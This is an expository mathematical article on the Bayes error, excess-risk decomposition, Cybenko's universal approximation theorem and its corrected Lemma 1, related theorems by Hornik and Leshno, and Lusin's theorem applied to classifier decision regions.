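# Universal approximation theorems and the Bayes error: what they guarantee for neural and random-feature classifiers

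## The Bayes error and the three reasons a classifier misses it

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of something, such as the pixels of a scan or the answers on a loan form, and returns a label. When the description does not determine the label, every rule errs at some minimum rate, called the Bayes error. The universal approximation theorems, one of the first of which George Cybenko proved in 1989, guarantee that a neural network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided it has enough units. Under mild conditions, some network can therefore classify almost as well as any rule could. This establishes only that such a network exists, and a trained classifier can still miss the Bayes error for reasons unrelated to what networks can represent.

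### The best possible rule

In the simplest case, there are two labels, 0 and 1. The input $X$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $Y$ is its label. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, describe the whole problem with two objects. The input distribution $P_X$ gives how often each input occurs, and the regression function $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the label is 1 given the input $x$. If $\eta(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the same input can come with either label. In their example, a doctor knows only the water content of a patient's body, and dehydration may come from drinking too little in hot weather or from severe diarrhoea.

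Now fix one input $x$. A rule that predicts 1 there is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and a rule that predicts 0 is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$. The best choice is the more probable label. The rule that makes this choice at every input is the Bayes classifier, $g^*$: it predicts 1 where $\eta(x)\ge 1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. No rule beats it at any single input, so no rule beats it on average. Its error probability is the Bayes error,

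$$L^* = \mathbf{E}\big[\min(\eta(X),\,1-\eta(X))\big],$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $P_X$. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) offers a helpful gloss on this formula: the Bayes error is the average uncertainty of the label.

As a running example, let the input $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $\eta(x)=x$. The label is then 1 with probability 0.9 at $x=0.9$ and with probability 0.5 at $x=0.5$. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when $x\ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. Its error at $x$ is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which rises from 0 to $1/2$ at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so its average is $1/4$. Even someone who knew the distribution exactly would therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

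The Bayes classifier depends on $\eta$ alone, but the Bayes error also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If $\eta(x)=x$ as before but every input equals $1/2$, $L^*$ rises to $1/2$. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with students whose chance of passing a course is $x/(c+x)$ after $x$ hours of study a week. If every student studies exactly $c$ hours, no classifier does better than random guessing. If study hours are uniformly distributed between 0 and $4c$, the Bayes error drops to about 0.306.

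### What lowers the Bayes error and what does not

$L^*$ does not depend on the network, the training set or the algorithm, so a larger model or more examples of the same kind will not change it. Different inputs can change it. In the running example, suppose that a second number $u$ is drawn uniformly from the same interval, independently of $x$, and that the label is 1 exactly when $u\le x$. Then $\eta(x)=x$, as before. A classifier that receives only $x$ has an error of at least $1/4$, but one that also receives $u$ can have zero error.

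Devroye and colleagues work through a less tidy version. A student passes when $T+B+E<7$, where $T$ is the hours of television watched, $B$ is the average number of beers per day, and $E$ stands for everything else that drags a student down. The three are independent, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1. The best rule and its error depend on which of them the classifier gets:

| Inputs available | Best rule predicts a pass when | Bayes error |
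|---|---|---|
| $T$, $B$ and $E$ | $T+B+E<7$ | 0 |
| $T$ and $B$ | $T+B<6.307$ | 0.01996 |
| $T$ only | $T<5.322$ | 0.02235 |
| none | always | 0.02964 |

In the last row, only about 3% of students fail, so predicting that every student passes is right about 97% of the time. The Bayes error can never exceed the share of the rarer class, so a low Bayes error may only mean that one class is rare.

Devroye and colleagues show that replacing $X$ by a function of $X$ never lowers the Bayes error. In the running example, replacing $x$ by a single bit that records whether $x$ is at least $1/2$ leaves the error at $1/4$, because the Bayes classifier uses only that bit. If the bit instead records whether $x$ is at least 0.8, the best rule based on it errs with probability 0.34. Likewise, a network's output layer receives only what the hidden layer passes on, so the hidden layer can preserve or lose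 information in the input but cannot add any.

A contest to predict school grades shows how high the floor might be. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) studied this contest, in which hundreds of researchers predicted the grades of 15-year-olds from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age 9. The best entry reached an $R^2$ of 0.19 on children held out of the training data, where 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect prediction. $R^2$ measures squared error rather than misclassification, but here too, part of the error depends only on the choice of features and outcome. The team interviewed 40 of the families and identified some sources of this error. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he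 had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey answer from before his tenth birthday could have recorded that. The 0.19 doesn't determine the floor, though, because there were only 2,121 training cases and some of the shortfall may be due to the algorithms.

The Bayes error $L^*$ is also hard to compute, so we can't simply subtract it from a classifier's error. Devroye and colleagues point out that no estimate of $L^*$ from data works well for every distribution. Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *BOLT*, add that in high dimensions the integral that defines $L^*$ is hard to evaluate even when the distribution is known.

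Better inputs help on average, but they can make particular cases less certain. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a sale looks almost impossible from the recorded features, but learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability towards one half. Extra inputs also make the model harder to fit. In an example from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), two classes overlap on one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added, but the model then needs more data.

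### The price of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier

The excess risk of a classifier $g$ is its error probability $L(g)$ minus $L^*$. It has an exact formula, on which almost everything that follows rests. Where $g$ and the Bayes classifier agree, they err equally often. Where they disagree, one of them errs with probability $\eta(x)$ and the other with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and the difference is $|2\eta(x)-1|$ in favour of the Bayes classifier. Averaging over the inputs gives

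$$L(g)-L^* = \int_{\{x:\,g(x)\neq g^*(x)\}} |2\eta(x)-1|\;dP_X(x).$$

This is an equality and needs no assumption about the distribution. The cost of a disagreement is its weight $|2\eta(x)-1|$, which is 1 where the label is certain and 0 where it is a coin flip. (It also follows that the choice of label at a point with $\eta(x)$ exactly $1/2$ makes no difference.)

In the running example, a rule that predicts 1 for inputs at or above a threshold $t$ has excess risk $(t-1/2)^2$. With $t=0.6$, the rule disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a tenth of all inputs, but its error rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. A rule that disagrees on a different tenth, by predicting 0 for inputs between 0.9 and 1, has excess risk 0.09, nine times as much.

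When a boundary is slightly out of place, the excess risk typically grows as the square of the error. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) calculates this for the logistic model, in which $\eta$ is an S-shaped curve in one input. For a small error in the boundary, the excess risk is approximately the square of that error, times the slope of $\eta$ at the true boundary, times the density of inputs there. In the running example, the slope and density both equal 1. Misplacing the boundary therefore adds little risk where $\eta$ crosses $1/2$ slowly or few inputs lie nearby, and much more where the crossing is steep and many inputs lie nearby.

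Many learning methods fit a real-valued function $f$ as an estimate of $\eta$ and predict 1 wherever $f(x)\ge 1/2$. The result is called a plug-in classifier. By the formula, it has zero excess risk if $f$ is on the same side of $1/2$ as $\eta$. For example, if $\eta(x)=x$, a function equal to 0.1 below $x=1/2$ and 0.9 from there on is off by as much as 0.4 near the middle, but its plug-in classifier is the Bayes classifier. An $f$ that is close to $\eta$ on average always gives a small excess risk, which is why theorems about approximating functions have consequences for classification.

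### Two families of classifiers

A one-hidden-layer network with $N$ units computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k).$$

Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ (the activation). Common choices are the S-shaped sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(z,0)$. Training adjusts the hidden weights $w_k$, the biases $b_k$ and the output weights $a_k$ together. In the running example, one ReLU unit with $a=w=1$ and $b=0$ is enough, because it returns $x$, which is $\eta$.

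A random-feature classifier uses the same formula but trains only the output weights $a_k$. The procedure in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* draws the hidden weights at random from a distribution chosen beforehand and keeps them fixed. It then passes every training example through the $N$ random units and fits the $a_k$. With the usual losses this fit is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and with squared loss it is ordinary linear least squares. The fit can only combine the units that were drawn.

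### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Fix a family of classifiers, for instance all networks with $N$ hidden units. Let $g_F$ be the member with the lowest error probability. Let $\hat g$ be the member that makes the fewest errors on the $n$ training examples; choosing it is called empirical risk minimisation. Let $\tilde g$ be the classifier that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

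$$L(\tilde g)-L^* = \underbrace{L(g_F)-L^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(\hat g)-L(g_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde g)-L(\hat g)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The identity holds because the middle terms cancel, and it assigns each part of the shortfall to a cause. Approximation error arises because the family may not contain the Bayes classifier, estimation error because the training sample is finite, and optimisation error because the search for $\hat g$ may stop at a different classifier. Statisticians had long worked with the first two. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* added the third and averaged each term over the random draw of the training set.

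In the running example, suppose the family consists of threshold rules whose threshold is at most 0.4. The best of them has its threshold at 0.4, with an approximation error of $0.1^2=0.01$. Suppose the rule with the fewest errors on some small sample has its threshold at 0.3. Its excess risk is 0.04, so the estimation error is 0.03. If the algorithm stops early at 0.2, the excess risk is 0.09 and the optimisation error is the remaining 0.05. If it stopped at 0.35, the optimisation error would be negative, because an unfinished search can happen to end closer to the Bayes threshold than a finished one. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the negative sign by measuring optimisation error on the training data, as the gap between the loss reached and the lowest loss attainable. The three terms then give an upper bound on the excess risk instead of adding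 up to it exactly.

Reducing one of these errors can increase another. Enlarging the family lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but typically raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet focused on the case where computing time runs out before the data do. In that case, a crude optimiser that processes more examples can reach a lower total error than a more precise one. Random-feature classifiers freeze the hidden weights, which shrinks the family, so their approximation error is at least as large as that of the full network with the same $N$, and it varies with the random draw of the weights. However, their optimisation error, measured in the convex loss that the procedure minimises, can be made negligible.

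Universal approximation concerns only the approximation error. For a sufficiently large $N$, some choice of weights brings that term below any chosen tolerance, regardless of the number of examples or the training algorithm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that approximation theory describes "what can be represented before training is considered". Jiao and colleagues note that the classical result is also qualitative, since it gives no rate at which the error falls as units are added. They also observe that analyses of the remaining terms often assume exact minimisation of the training loss, which makes the optimisation error zero. In the running example, one ReLU unit is enough to make the approximation error zero, but a learner with twenty examples must still place a threshold using their labels, five of which, on average, contradict the Bayes classifier.

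## Cybenko's theorem: networks approximate every continuous function

In the running example, one ReLU unit reproduces $\eta$ exactly, but only because $\eta$ is a straight line. Regression functions can have any shape, so the approximation error can go to zero on every problem only if networks can approximate every shape. Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that they can, for continuous functions on a bounded region. The proof is short and mostly standard functional analysis, but one step in the printed version is false. The step is easy to repair, though it was still causing authors trouble in 2025 and 2026.

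### The statement

Cybenko approximates continuous real-valued functions on the unit cube $I=[0,1]^d$, the set of inputs whose $d$ coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. The set of these functions is written $C(I)$. The distance between two of them is the sup norm of their difference, which is the largest gap between their values anywhere on the cube. A family of functions is dense in $C(I)$ if, for every $f$ in $C(I)$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some member of the family stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point of the cube.

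The theorems place one of two conditions on the activation function $\sigma$. One is that $\sigma$ is *sigmoidal*, meaning that $\sigma(t)$ approaches 1 as $t \to \infty$ and 0 as $t \to -\infty$. The logistic function is sigmoidal, and Cybenko's definition also allows functions that decrease over some intervals.

The other condition is more abstract and uses signed measures. A signed measure $\mu$ gives each region of the cube an amount of mass that may be negative, like a distribution of electric charge. Cybenko calls $\sigma$ *discriminatory* if the only finite signed measure with

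$$\int_I \sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for all } w\in\mathbb{R}^d,\ b\in\mathbb{R}$$

is the zero measure. In other words, no arrangement of charge balances to zero against every possible unit, unless there is no charge at all.

> **Theorem 1.** If $\sigma$ is continuous and discriminatory, the finite sums $\sum_{k=1}^N a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$ are dense in $C(I)$.
>
> **Theorem 2.** If $\sigma$ is continuous and sigmoidal, these sums are dense in $C(I)$.

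The sums are exactly the one-hidden-layer networks, and $N$ can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Theorem 2 follows from Theorem 1 because every bounded measurable sigmoidal function is discriminatory (Cybenko's Lemma 1). The restriction to a bounded region matters because a network of logistic units approaches a constant as its input goes to infinity, so it must miss the sine function by at least 1 somewhere on the real line.

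### From a missing function to a balanced charge

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that networks cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily closely. The sum of two networks is a network with as many units as both together, and any multiple of a network is also a network, so networks of all sizes form a linear space. (Berzal (2026) points out in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* that this step implicitly assumes the number of units $N$ is not fixed, because the sum of two networks with $N$ units usually needs more than $N$.) Adding all the limits of networks gives a closed linear space, which by assumption is still not the whole of $C(I)$.

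By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a continuous linear functional $L$, a rule that turns each function into a number and respects sums and multiples, which is zero on every network but not on every function in $C(I)$. A similar functional in ordinary space is the signed distance from a plane through the origin, which is zero on the plane and nonzero off it. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional on $C(I)$ is an integral against a finite signed measure, so $L(h)=\int_I h\,d\mu$ for some $\mu$. A single unit is a network, so the integral of every unit against $\mu$ is zero. If $\sigma$ is discriminatory, $\mu$ must be zero, and then $L$ is zero everywhere, which contradicts the choice of $L$. This proves Theorem 1.

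The activation $\sigma(t)=t$ gives an example of such a measure, because in one dimension its networks are all straight lines and cannot approximate every continuous function. The measure with charge $+1$ at $x=0$, $-2$ at $x=1/2$ and $+1$ at $x=1$ integrates $h$ to $h(0)-2h(1/2)+h(1)$, which is 0 for every straight line and $1/2$ for $h(x)=x^2$. The absolute values of the charges sum to 4, so the integral of any function within $\delta$ of $x^2$ everywhere is at least $1/2-4\delta$. Since the integral of a line is 0, every line differs from $x^2$ by at least $1/8$ somewhere on $[0,1]$, however many units the network has.

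The charges do not cancel for a steep sigmoid that rises at $x=3/4$. The sigmoid is almost 0 at the first two charges and almost 1 at the last, so its integral against the charges is close to 1.

### Steepening the sigmoid

Lemma 1 turns this trick into a general argument. Suppose that $\mu$ integrates every unit to zero. Choose weights $w$, a bias $b$ and a number $\varphi$, and look at the units $\sigma(\lambda(w\cdot x+b)+\varphi)$ as $\lambda$ grows. The hyperplane $\Pi$ where $w\cdot x+b=0$ cuts space in two. On the open half-space $H$ where $w\cdot x+b>0$, the unit's output tends to 1. On the opposite side it tends to 0. On $\Pi$ itself it equals $\sigma(\varphi)$ for every $\lambda$. Since all these units share a common bound, the bounded convergence theorem allows the limit to pass inside the integral, and

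$$\sigma(\varphi)\,\mu(\Pi)+\mu(H)=0 .$$

The equation holds for every $\varphi$, and a sigmoidal function takes at least two different values. Berzal writes the equation for two values of $\varphi$ at which $\sigma$ differs and subtracts one from the other. This gives $\mu(\Pi)=0$, and the equation then gives $\mu(H)=0$. So the net charge is zero on every hyperplane and every half-space.

If the measure were nonnegative, the proof would end here, because some half-space contains the whole cube, so the cube would have measure zero. A signed measure can give the cube measure zero because its positive and negative parts cancel. The proof must therefore still show that no nonzero signed measure vanishes on every half-space, and Cybenko made a mistake in this step.

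### The error in Lemma 1

Cybenko's plan was to show that the Fourier transform of $\mu$,

$$\hat\mu(w)=\int_I e^{i\,w\cdot x}\,d\mu(x),$$

is zero for every $w$. A finite measure with zero Fourier transform is itself zero, so this would be enough. Now fix $w$. For any interval of the real line, the points $x$ with $w\cdot x$ in that interval form a slab of the cube, and its charge is zero because a slab is the difference of two half-spaces. It follows that $\int_I h(w\cdot x)\,d\mu(x)=0$ for every step function $h$ with finitely many steps. The remaining task is to pass from step functions to the sine and cosine that make up $e^{i\,w\cdot x}$.

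Cybenko did this by incorrectly asserting that step functions (in the paper, "simple functions") are dense in $L^\infty(\mathbb{R})$, the space of bounded measurable functions on the real line. A step function with finitely many steps is constant from some point on, while the sine keeps oscillating between $-1$ and $1$, so the two differ by at least 1 somewhere.

Three years later, Cybenko (1992) published a one-page correction to *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that replaced the real line with a bounded interval $J$ containing $w\cdot x$ for every $x$ in the cube. The sine oscillates only finitely many times on $J$, so a step function with fine enough steps approximates it as closely as desired. Step functions can't do this for every bounded function on $J$, for example one that oscillates faster and faster towards a point, but the proof needs only the sine and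 cosine. Cybenko thanks Raymond Melton, who found the error and supplied a proof, and notes that Dahmen and Micchelli had earlier used the same technique to reduce the problem from many dimensions to one.

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a survey by Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), reproduces Cybenko's proof with the false density claim uncorrected. Wang (2025), in *A Note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, points out the mistake without citing the 1992 correction, and suggests that it may not be fixable along the lines of Cybenko's argument. The theorem still holds, as Wang says, because others had proved more general versions by other means. Wang leaves open whether a signed measure must be zero if it vanishes on every hyperplane and every half-space, but guesses that the answer is "probably negative", on the grounds that half-spaces are too large to determine a measure.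 There is some reason for caution, since in 1971 Roy Davies constructed a compact metric space with two different probability measures that agree on every closed ball.

### Why half-spaces are enough

The answer to Wang's question is nevertheless yes, and the proof is short. For a fixed direction $w$, we project the charge onto a line by defining $\mu_w(B)$, for each set $B$ of real numbers, as the charge of all points $x$ in the cube with $w\cdot x\in B$. The charge of a half-line $(t,\infty)$ is the charge of the half-space where $w\cdot x>t$, which is zero. Subtracting one half-line from another shows that every interval $(s,t]$ has zero charge too.

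Next, cut the interval $J$ into pieces of this form, each of length at most $\delta$, and replace $e^{iu}$ on each piece by its value at the left end. The resulting staircase integrates to exactly zero, because every piece has zero charge. The replacement changes $e^{iu}$ by at most $\delta$ at any point, so

$$|\hat\mu(w)|=\left|\int_J e^{iu}\,d\mu_w(u)\right|\le \delta\,|\mu|(I),$$

where $|\mu|(I)$ is the total charge on the cube, counted without signs. That total is finite and $\delta$ can be as small as we like, so $\hat\mu(w)=0$. The direction $w$ was arbitrary, so the whole Fourier transform is zero, and therefore $\mu=0$. This completes the proof of Lemma 1 and with it Theorem 2.

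Statisticians know the underlying fact as the Cramér–Wold theorem: the projections of a distribution onto all lines determine the distribution. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) used the same projection and then the same Fourier step the year before Cybenko's correction appeared.

Wang's intuition would be right if only some directions were available. On the unit square, put charge $+1$ at the corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and $-1$ at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Any half-plane with a horizontal or vertical edge contains no corners, all four, or one positive and one negative corner, so its net charge is zero. Only a half-plane with a slanted edge can have nonzero net charge, such as $x_1+x_2>1.5$, which contains only the corner $(1,1)$. If each hidden unit takes only one of the two inputs, the network is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, and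 its integral against this charge is zero. The integral of the product $x_1x_2$ is 1. By the same reasoning as with the straight lines, any such network, whatever its size, differs from the product by at least $1/4$ somewhere on the square. Networks can approximate functions in which the inputs interact because their units take weighted sums of the inputs.

### Which activation functions work

Cybenko's argument uses a sigmoid because it needs an activation that approaches a step function as its input is scaled up. Later work soon relaxed this requirement. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed discontinuous sigmoids, and Hornik (1991) dropped the sigmoidal shape. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that,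 under mild conditions, the activation only has to be nonpolynomial, and that this is also necessary.

| Result | Condition on $\sigma$ | Functions approximated | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko, Theorem 2 | continuous, sigmoidal | continuous, on the unit cube | largest gap |
| Hornik and colleagues | non-decreasing from 0 to 1, jumps allowed | continuous, on any compact set | largest gap |
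| Hornik, Theorem 1 | bounded, not constant | all of $L^p(\mu)$, for any finite measure $\mu$ | average gap under $\mu$ |
| Hornik, Theorem 2 | continuous, bounded, not constant | continuous, on any compact set | largest gap |
| Leshno and colleagues | continuous: if and only if not a polynomial | continuous, on any compact set | largest gap |

(A compact set, in this setting, is one that is closed and bounded.)

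Hornik, Stinchcombe and White took a route that avoids signed measures, so the error in Lemma 1 has no bearing on it. They first allow networks to multiply units together as well as add them. Products and sums of such networks are again such networks, and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general criterion for density, applies at once. To remove the products, they use cosine units, because

$$\cos a\,\cos b=\tfrac12\cos(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos(a-b)$$

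turns a product of two units into a sum of two units. Finally they build the cosine, on any bounded interval, from a staircase of whatever S-shaped units the network actually has. Their results circulated in 1988, and they note that Cybenko reached the uniform result independently. Ken-ichi Funahashi published another proof in 1989, using Fourier analysis, for continuous activations that are bounded and increasing.

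Hornik's first theorem is the one that bears most directly on classification. The distance in $L^p(\mu)$ is

$$\left(\int |f(x)-g(x)|^p\,d\mu(x)\right)^{1/p},$$

for any $p\ge 1$. With $p=1$ and $\mu$ equal to the input distribution $P_X$, this is the average gap between $f$ and $g$ over the inputs that actually occur. The inputs need not be bounded, so Gaussian inputs are allowed, and the target may have jumps. Cybenko's own step beyond continuous targets, his Theorem 3 on decision regions, goes through Lusin's theorem and requires a continuous sigmoid. (Anyone who looks up Hornik's Theorem 1 should know that it contains a misprint. The condition there reads "unbounded", but the abstract and the proof both require a bounded $\sigma$.)

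Hornik concluded that universality comes from the architecture and not the particular activation function. Leshno and colleagues showed that the only exceptions are polynomial activations. If $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, then each unit is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the inputs, and so is any sum of units. For example, with $\sigma(t)=t^2$ and one input, every network is a quadratic, and no quadratic approximates $x^3$ on $[0,1]$ with a maximum error below $1/32$. Three units are enough to produce every quadratic, so adding more does not reduce the error.

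Their proof that everything else works is easiest for a smooth $\sigma$ and one input. The difference quotient

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+b)-\sigma(wx+b)}{h}$$

is a network with two units. As $h$ shrinks, it approaches the derivative with respect to $w$, which at $w=0$ is $x\,\sigma'(b)$. Repeating this $k$ times gives $x^k\sigma^{(k)}(b)$, where $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. Because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, for each $k$ there is some bias $b$ at which $\sigma^{(k)}(b)$ is not zero. Dividing by that number shows that networks can approximate every power of $x$, hence every polynomial, and hence, by Weierstrass's theorem, every continuous function on an interval.

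If $\sigma$ is not smooth, Leshno and colleagues average it against a smooth bump. The average is a limit of finite sums of shifted copies of $\sigma$, so networks can approximate it. If any of these averages is not a polynomial, the previous argument applies to that average. If all of them are polynomials, a further argument shows that their degrees have a common bound and that $\sigma$ is itself a polynomial. To extend the result from one input to $d$ inputs, they use the fact that sums of functions of the form $g(w\cdot x)$ are dense in the continuous functions of $d$ variables. Their theorem also covers discontinuous activations that are bounded on every bounded interval and whose discontinuities, together with their limit points, form a set of length zero. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Allan Pinkus, one of Leshno's coauthors, later traced the result back to work by Schwartz from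 1944.

The ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorems do not cover it directly, but the 1993 theorem does because the ReLU is not a polynomial. The difference $\max(z,0)-\max(z-1,0)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $z=0$ and $z=1$ and is flat elsewhere, so it is a continuous sigmoid. A pair of ReLU units can therefore replace each sigmoidal unit in Cybenko's theorem.

The bias matters as well as the activation. Leshno and colleagues give the example of sine units without a bias. Every sum of functions $\sin(wx)$ is 0 at $x=0$, where the cosine is 1, so no such sum can approximate the cosine. With a bias, a single unit represents it exactly, since $\sin(x+\pi/2)=\cos x$.

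### A network built by hand

None of the proofs by contradiction produces a network. In one dimension, with step units, there is a direct construction, which Mukherjee and Talukdar describe as one of the easiest universal approximation theorems to prove. Let $f$ be a function on $[0,1]$ with Lipschitz constant $C$, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le C|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Let $\sigma(z)$ be 1 for $z\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Then

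$$N=\left\lceil \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

units are enough to stay within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, where the brackets round up to a whole number.

The network has $N$ units, and unit $j$ switches on when $x$ reaches $t_j=j/N$, for $j=0,1,\dots,N-1$. The first unit has output weight $f(0)$, and each later unit has output weight $f(t_j)-f(t_{j-1})$. When $x$ lies between $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$, the first $j+1$ units are on, and their weights add up to $f(t_j)$, which is the network's output. Since $t_j$ is at most $1/N$ to the left of $x$, the output differs from $f(x)$ by at most $C/N\le\varepsilon$.

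For $\eta(x)=x$ the Lipschitz constant is 1, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires ten units. The output climbs in steps of 0.1 and reaches $1/2$ exactly at $x=1/2$, so the plug-in classifier is the Bayes classifier. With a tolerance of 0.15 the formula gives seven units. The output first exceeds $1/2$ at $x=4/7$, and the excess risk is only $(4/7-1/2)^2$, or about 0.005, even though the output can differ from $\eta$ by almost 0.15.

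The formula gives an upper bound that is sometimes very loose. If $\eta$ is a steep logistic curve whose slope reaches 50, the formula gives 500 step units for a tolerance of 0.1, but one logistic unit with the right weight and bias reproduces the curve exactly. The number of units a function needs depends on how well its shape matches the activation.

### When a network fails anyway

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White argued from their theorem that if networks can approximate essentially any function, then a failure in an application must be due to inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target.

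In the terms used so far, too few hidden units means approximation error, and the lack of a deterministic relationship means a Bayes error above zero. "Inadequate learning" combines estimation error and optimisation error, which anyone trying to fix a failing classifier needs to separate, because more data reduces estimation error and a better search reduces optimisation error. The conclusion still holds as a process of elimination, since it correctly rules out the explanation that one-hidden-layer networks are in principle unable to represent the target.

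They also argued that the good results networks had shown by 1989 were "not just flukes" but a reflection of universal approximation. This inference is much weaker. Polynomials of unlimited degree are also dense in the continuous functions, by Weierstrass's theorem, and so are the staircases of the previous section in one dimension. Density may be necessary for success on a wide range of problems, but many methods that perform worse than networks on the same tasks also have it, so it cannot explain why networks do better.

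### What the statement leaves out

Cybenko noted that the theorem proves only that an approximating network exists, and that it assumes no constraints on the number of units or the size of the weights. Cybenko strongly suspected, but did not prove, that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", because difficulty tends to grow with the input dimension. In 1993, Andrew Barron proved bounds that give explicit numbers of units for one class of functions.

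The size of the weights receives less attention, but the proofs depend on letting it grow. Cybenko's steepening sends the hidden weights to infinity. The difference quotients of Leshno and colleagues keep the hidden weights small and divide by $h$ instead, which sends the output weights to infinity. Even the running example shows the effect. Two logistic units can imitate the line $\eta(x)=x$ on $[0,1]$ through the formula

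$$\frac{4}{h}\big(\sigma(hx)-\sigma(0)\big),$$

with an error of at most about $h^2/12$. An error of 0.0001 requires $h\approx 0.035$ and output weights of about $\pm115$. Each further hundredfold gain in accuracy multiplies these weights by ten. The output is then a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in either weight swamps it. A training procedure that penalises large weights, or computes with limited precision, may never reach the network whose existence the theorem guarantees.

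Cybenko's theorem also does not provide a way to find the weights. Its proof assumes that no suitable network exists and derives a contradiction, which does not show which network works. The staircase construction does give explicit weights, but they are differences between values of $f$ at known points. In classification, $f$ is the regression function $\eta$, and a learner never observes $\eta(x)$, only labels that are 1 with that probability.

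## Lusin's theorem: from continuous functions to decision regions

Cybenko's Theorem 2 is about continuous functions, but a classifier outputs 0 or 1 and jumps between them. In the running example, the Bayes classifier jumps at $x=1/2$. Lusin's theorem (1912) implies that every decision rule agrees with a continuous function outside a set that can be as small as desired. Cybenko combined the two theorems to prove that some network reproduces any given rule on all but a small set of inputs. How much this result helps a classifier depends on which measure defines "small" and on where the set lies.

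### Why the sup norm fails at a jump

Let $f(x)$ be 0 for $x<1/2$ and 1 for $x\ge 1/2$, and suppose a continuous function $h$ stays within $c$ of $f$ everywhere. Then $h(x)\le c$ to the left of $1/2$, and by continuity $h(1/2)\le c$. But $f(1/2)=1$, so $h(1/2)\ge 1-c$. Hence $1-c\le c$, so $c$ is at least $1/2$.

The argument works in any dimension. The line segment from an input labelled 0 to an input labelled 1 contains a point with inputs of both labels arbitrarily close to it, and approaching that point through inputs of each label gives the same two inequalities. Every rule on the unit cube that uses both labels is therefore at least $1/2$ away from every continuous function in the sup norm. The constant function $1/2$ is exactly $1/2$ away from every rule, so no network with continuous units is closer to such a rule than this constant.

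The sup norm measures only the error at the worst input. A classifier's error probability depends on how many inputs it gets wrong, so a better criterion allows large errors on a small set of inputs.

### The theorem

A measure assigns sizes to sets. Length, area and volume are familiar examples, all called Lebesgue measure. The input distribution $P_X$ is also a measure, since it assigns a probability to each set of inputs. A function $f$ is measurable if, for every number $t$, the set where $f>t$ has a well-defined size. Hornik and colleagues remark that measurable functions include virtually every function of interest in applications.

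> **Lusin's theorem.** Let $\mu$ be a finite measure on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and $f$ a measurable function. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there are a continuous function $h$ and a closed set $F$ such that $h=f$ on $F$ and the complement of $F$ has measure less than $\varepsilon$.

The notes *Littlewood's Three Principles* state Lusin's theorem for length on the real line. It is one of the three rules of thumb with which J. E. Littlewood summed up measure theory. *Egoroff's and Lusin's Theorems* adds that if $f$ is bounded, the continuous function $h$ can be chosen to have the same bound.

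For a rule with two labels, the proof is short. It needs one standard fact, that every measurable set contains a closed set with almost all of its measure. Choose a closed set $K_1$ inside the region labelled 1 and a closed set $K_0$ inside the region labelled 0, each missing less than $\varepsilon/2$ of its region. Write $d(x,K)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $K$, and let

$$h(x)=\frac{d(x,K_0)}{d(x,K_0)+d(x,K_1)} .$$

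The two sets are closed and have no point in common, so the denominator is never zero and $h$ is continuous. It equals 1 on $K_1$ and 0 on $K_0$, so it agrees with the rule on $F=K_0\cup K_1$. (If one of the sets is empty, a constant $h$ works.)

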